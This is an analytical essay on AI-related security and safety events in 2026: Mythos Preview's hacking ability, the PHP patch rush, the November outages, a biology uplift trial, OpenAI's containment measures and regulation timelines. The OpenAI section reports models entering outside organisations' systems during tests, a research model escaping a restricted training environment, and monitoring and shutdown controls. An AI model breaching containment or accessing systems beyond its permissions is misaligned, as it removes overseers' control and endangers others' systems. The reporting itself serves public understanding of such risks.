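On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. The recipients named in Fortune (2026) were all American companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

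By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more partner organisations. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The first partners had a head start on the public of about nine weeks, and the new ones about a week.

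Some commentators thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the British government's AI Security Institute found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, as described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a weakness in a program from exploiting it to break in, both of which an attacker has to do. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an error range of three to 13 months.

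It is less clear that the model was much better at finding weaknesses. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them for as long. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

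Wealth may have helped whether it was the model or the spending that made the difference. If it was the model, Anthropic's partners got protection that other organisations couldn't buy at any price, but if it was the spending, any organisation with enough money could have had much the same protection earlier.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes access to Mythos as originally limited to a few major technology companies. Even after the expansion, only about 200 organisations had it. A town council or a small hospital had to wait for someone else to find and fix the flaws in its software. Such organisations still benefit, because a repair that Microsoft makes to Windows can protect users everywhere, much as an American weather satellite helps a fisherman in Bangladesh. But users have to install the repair, and attackers can study it to learn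 what was wrong with the old version. Google has found hackers using AI to do this, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run programs on a web server. Researchers had found at least one of the flaws with the help of AI. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night to update their systems.

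The maintainers could have fixed part of the problem much earlier. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, says somebody first noticed an underlying fault in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026). Difficult technical choices and a shortage of specialists delayed the fix. Some of the world's richest companies depend on PHP, which is free, but each can leave the others to pay for its upkeep.

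Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Still, the early damage was smaller than security researchers had feared. Two days after the fixes, they had seen activity by networks of hijacked computers but no wave of successful break-ins, as Jones (2026) reports in *PHP exploitation moves at slower-than-expected pace, but millions remain at risk*.

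The security firm Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million servers that had been running vulnerable versions of PHP and found that 33.5 percent had a fixed version by 27 October. The share was 26.2 percent in the United States and 3.8 percent in China. Because the American rate was below the average for the whole group, servers in some other countries must have done considerably better. That is a reason to doubt that American wealth, or the higher American score on the IMF's index, explains the gap with China.

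The age of the software made a bigger difference. Among servers running versions that the PHP project still supports, 68.6 percent had the fix, compared with 6.4 percent of those running older versions. These figures imply that about 56 percent of the servers ran older versions, and that these made up about four fifths of the servers without the fix. Some servers running older versions may have been safe, because other suppliers offer fixes for those versions.

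Old software can't fully explain China's low rate. Even if every Chinese server had run an outdated version, about 6.4 percent would have had the fix at the average rate for such versions. Bitsight's data don't establish the cause, but the firm found that servers got the fix faster where a hosting company managed PHP for its customers, so part of what money buys here may be having someone else do routine maintenance.

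### The outages of November 2026

Urgent repairs can also cause failures. On 11 November Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide grounding in 25 years. Systems failed at JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines on 16 November, and at Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency the next day.

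Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack, and that the government saw no sign of a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI had not caused it. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

AI was indirectly involved in at least one of the outages. The NSA said its internal network had failed during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that some systems had not come back up after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert. If Clayton is right, AI helped find a dangerous flaw and the hurried repair caused an outage. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened at the other organisations.

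Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, explains why such accidents may become more common. As chief information officer of Chicago, he used to let patches "bake in", waiting while other organisations found out whether they broke anything. Attackers now exploit some flaws within days, so waiting is dangerous too. Organisations also have many more patches to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single October release.

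If each repair has a one-in-2,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 100 repairs in a month has about a 5 percent chance of an outage that month. With 1,100 repairs, the chance is about 42 percent.

Most of the organisations that failed in November had plenty of money, and Goldstein blames the way companies spend it. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 40 percent of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic systems, and 62 percent said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced compromises in areas including security. Managers see no visible return from preventing an outage. The mayor of Fudai, the Japanese town with the tall sea wall, had the same problem until the tsunami came.

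### A trial with novices in a laboratory

AI companies and governments also worry that AI could help people with little training make a dangerous virus. Researchers have tested part of this danger before any disaster, much as the Franklin Institute blew up boilers in a quarry. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

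Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells. Of the people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at this, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

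The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A real attempt would be harder in one way, because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person could practise for much longer.

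The results also dated quickly, because the trial ended in August 2025 and companies had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

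The trial provides evidence about the hazard but little about the effect of wealth. It suggests that in 2025 the difficulty of laboratory work still protected people in rich and poor countries alike. That protection depends on what the technology can do, so it could weaken everywhere at once.

### Pauses and containment at OpenAI

AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered the systems of real outside organisations during tests in 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI responded in August by pausing some training for two weeks and introducing new monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that automated tools are to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. Staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 percent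 to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A research model nevertheless got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Before the pause ended on 1 October, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any further training of this kind. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI described this only as a goal.

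OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company's most advanced training ran without live internet access, and its strongest models continually tested the containment. A central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone still has to decide to give that order, so the hour that the August rules allow for detecting and checking a problem may matter more than the 35 seconds.

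OpenAI went from its first new rules to a much stricter set in about three months, while Congress took 14 years to get from its weak steamboat law to an effective one. Wealth probably helped, since a company has to be rich to leave its best computers idle and pay a fifth more for monitoring. It also helped that the incidents were survivable and the company could change its rules without anyone else's consent. But a company's rules do not bind its competitors, and The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

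### How long the laws took

Governments have mostly moved more slowly. The table dates each set of rules from its first official draft or, for California, from the bill's introduction.

| Rules | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| California's law on frontier AI | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |

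OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company deals with the models that the European and Californian laws cover.

The dates in the table make the European and Californian laws look faster than they were. Most of the AI Act did not apply until later. The first draft had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, because it was written 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, and they took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the draft. In California, the governor vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, so the state took almost two years in all.

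China is poorer than the European Union or California, but it adopted its rules fastest. Those rules mostly cover what public chatbots may produce, which is narrower than regulating all of AI, and the government did not need to negotiate with an independent parliament. These three cases suggest that the speed of regulation depends more on the political system and the scope of the law than on income.

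All three governments acted before AI had caused a large disaster, whereas Congress regulated steamboats only after large disasters. But AI changes much faster than steamboats did. At the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than a hundredfold between the first draft of the AI Act and the day it came into force.

### What four years cannot show

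AI has not yet caused a disaster that killed large numbers of people, so nobody can tell from experience whether rich countries would lose fewer lives in one. Four years without a disaster are weak evidence that the danger is small. Even if the chance of a disaster had been 10 percent each year, the chance of getting through all four without one would have been about two in three. For most of that time, the models in use were also much weaker than today's.

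Countries use AI at different rates, which makes it harder to compare the harm they suffer from it. If a quarter of people in richer countries use AI and one in seven do elsewhere, and every user faces the same danger, richer countries would suffer about 1.75 times as much harm per person from ordinary use. Richer countries also have more security firms and journalists to notice harm. In poorer countries it may go unrecorded, as most COVID-19 deaths in sub-Saharan Africa did.

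Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Anthropic decided who would get Mythos Preview and published the number of flaws its partners found. OpenAI described its model's escape and the measures it took afterwards. Companies have reasons to make their models sound powerful and their precautions sound adequate. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them can also seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look, just as countries that counted their COVID-19 deaths properly seemed to have coped worse than countries that missed most of them.
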